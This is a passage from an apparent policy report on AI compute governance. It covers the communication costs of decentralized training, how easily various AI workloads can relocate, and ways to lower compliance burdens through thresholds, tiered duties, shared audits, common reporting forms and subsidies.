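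Dispersed training could make all these moves easier, because a developer would no longer need one enormous data center. The obstacle is communication. In ordinary training, groups of chips work on different data and then combine their results after every step. For a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, one exchange involves about 2 terabytes. Over a connection of 100 gigabits per second it would take

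(2 × 10^12 bytes × 8) ÷ 10^11 bits per second = 160 seconds.

If each training step takes 10 seconds and exchanging results between sites takes 160 seconds, an exchange after every step makes training 17 times slower. Newer methods let each site work alone for hundreds of steps. An exchange every 500 steps adds 160 seconds to 5,000 seconds of work, or about 3 percent. However, the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which can make training less effective, and each site still needs enough chips to run the whole model.

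In late 2024 the startup Prime Intellect used such a method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines on three continents. Training on a trillion tokens took about 6 × 10^22 operations, at the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. That is about one-1,700th of the reporting threshold that Commerce proposed that year. Larger runs are surely possible now, two years later. For a frontier developer, however, the practical use of these methods is to link a few very large data centers when no single site has enough power, and those sites are as visible as any others.

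### What holds large workloads in place

Access to power, chips and staff does more than any rule to keep the largest workloads where they are. A developer that has waited years for a power line will not abandon the site over an audit. Contracts have a similar effect, since Anthropic's commitments to future leases are far larger than any of the compliance costs in the table. But these constraints hold only existing workloads in place. A developer choosing its next site may go abroad because power is scarce at home, and could then pick between two foreign locations based on which has lighter rules.

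Rules can also continue to apply to a chip after it is moved. Morrison Foerster noted that the November 2026 rule covers later transfers and changes of use, so hardware moved from Malaysia to Germany is still subject to it. Nvidia's suspension of shipments shows that the supplier can stop a whole region's growth within days.

Chips that have already arrived keep working, though, and this rule then mainly controls who uses them. To require protection for model weights or prompt reports of theft after the chips arrive, a grantor would have to write those duties into the license.

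The differences between workloads are large enough that a single judgment about displacement would be misleading.

| Workload | How easily it can move | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining a small published model | Very easily | A few chips are enough |
| Training a biological model with 10^23 operations | Easily | 100 H100s could finish in 29 days |
| Running a finished model for the public | Fairly easily | It can be split among many sites, but users want fast replies and the weights must be copied |
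| Serving a government agency or bank | With difficulty | The customer's terms follow the work |
| Training a frontier model with 10^26 operations or more | With great difficulty | It needs about 100,000 H100s for 29 days, with power and fast connections |

The biological model is the most worrying entry. At IFP's figure of about $1.35 per chip-hour, computing for the training run would cost around $94,000, less than a small contractor pays for Level 2 certification. A developer that wanted to avoid security duties could train the model almost anywhere, and it might be more dangerous than a chatbot trained with a thousand times as much compute.

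### Ways to lower the burden

Size thresholds are the simplest remedy, but their effect depends on what they measure. If Commerce's 2024 proposal had exempted firms with fewer than 500 employees, nearly all the resellers the department counted would have been exempt. A compute threshold suits frontier training better, since a company with few employees can run a huge cluster. It would still not cover the $94,000 biological model unless the grantor set a lower limit for such work.

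Thresholds also discourage firms just below them from growing. Suppose a duty that costs $1 million a year applies to firms with at least 1,000 chips, and each chip earns $5,000 a year in profit. A firm with 999 chips would have to add 200 more to recover the cost, so it may stop growing or split itself in two. Grantors can reduce this effect by phasing duties in as a firm expands and by counting the chips of companies under common ownership together.

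Tiered duties keep small firms in the system. A small defense contractor that may assess itself at CMMC Level 2 saves about $67,000 over three years compared with outside certification, but the government has less assurance that the contractor meets the requirements. The Defense Department created CMMC because its inspector general had found that contractors did not consistently apply the security measures they had promised. Self-assessment with occasional outside checks is reasonable where a breach would do limited harm, but not for protecting the weights of a dangerous model.

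Mutual recognition of audits would save money without lowering the standard, as long as the audits cover the same things. FedRAMP, for example, had 300 approved services by April 2023, with 1,478 uses of approvals across the 24 largest agencies, or about five per service. The Defense Department records each CMMC result in one database so that a contractor need not prove its compliance again for every contract. But the department refused to accept certificates under ISO 27001, a common international security standard, in place of CMMC assessments, because the two have different requirements.

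That refusal was defensible, but partial credit would have been better. An assessor could accept the evidence for overlapping measures and test only the gaps. With wider recognition, one careless audit could mislead every grantor that relies on it, so each grantor should keep the right to ask questions and reopen a review.

Shared reporting forms would ease the burden on smaller firms with the fewest trade-offs. Two providers told GAO that creating and maintaining FedRAMP's paperwork was difficult and slow, and one had to write new security documents to fit FedRAMP's templates. During a breach, the same few employees may be trying to stop the intruder and fill in several agencies' forms. A common first notice could cover what happened, when, which systems were affected and whom to call, and agencies could ask specialized questions later. Combining every agency's questions in one form would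 be worse than the present arrangement. Even a short common notice would require agencies to agree on definitions, and sending it to more recipients would make it easier to leak.

Public money can help when a firm cannot afford to meet a necessary requirement. The Defense Department expected 1,926 small firms to seek outside certification in the program's second year, at about $31,000 each for the assessor, or roughly $60 million in total. The department declined a commenter's suggestion that it pay these fees and said it would offer training and other resources instead. Even with a subsidy for the assessor, a firm would still have to pay for the security measures, which may cost more.

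A grantor could provide the security measures itself, for example by giving small developers space on a government-run cluster with restricted storage for weights and staff who watch for intruders. Biden's order on federal land, since revoked, offered small bidders a more limited form of support, technical help. A government-run cluster would be expensive, and a thief who broke into it might reach many firms' models at once. Paying small developers to rent secure space from Amazon or Microsoft would cost the government less and could start sooner, but it would strengthen the companies that already own most of the computing power.
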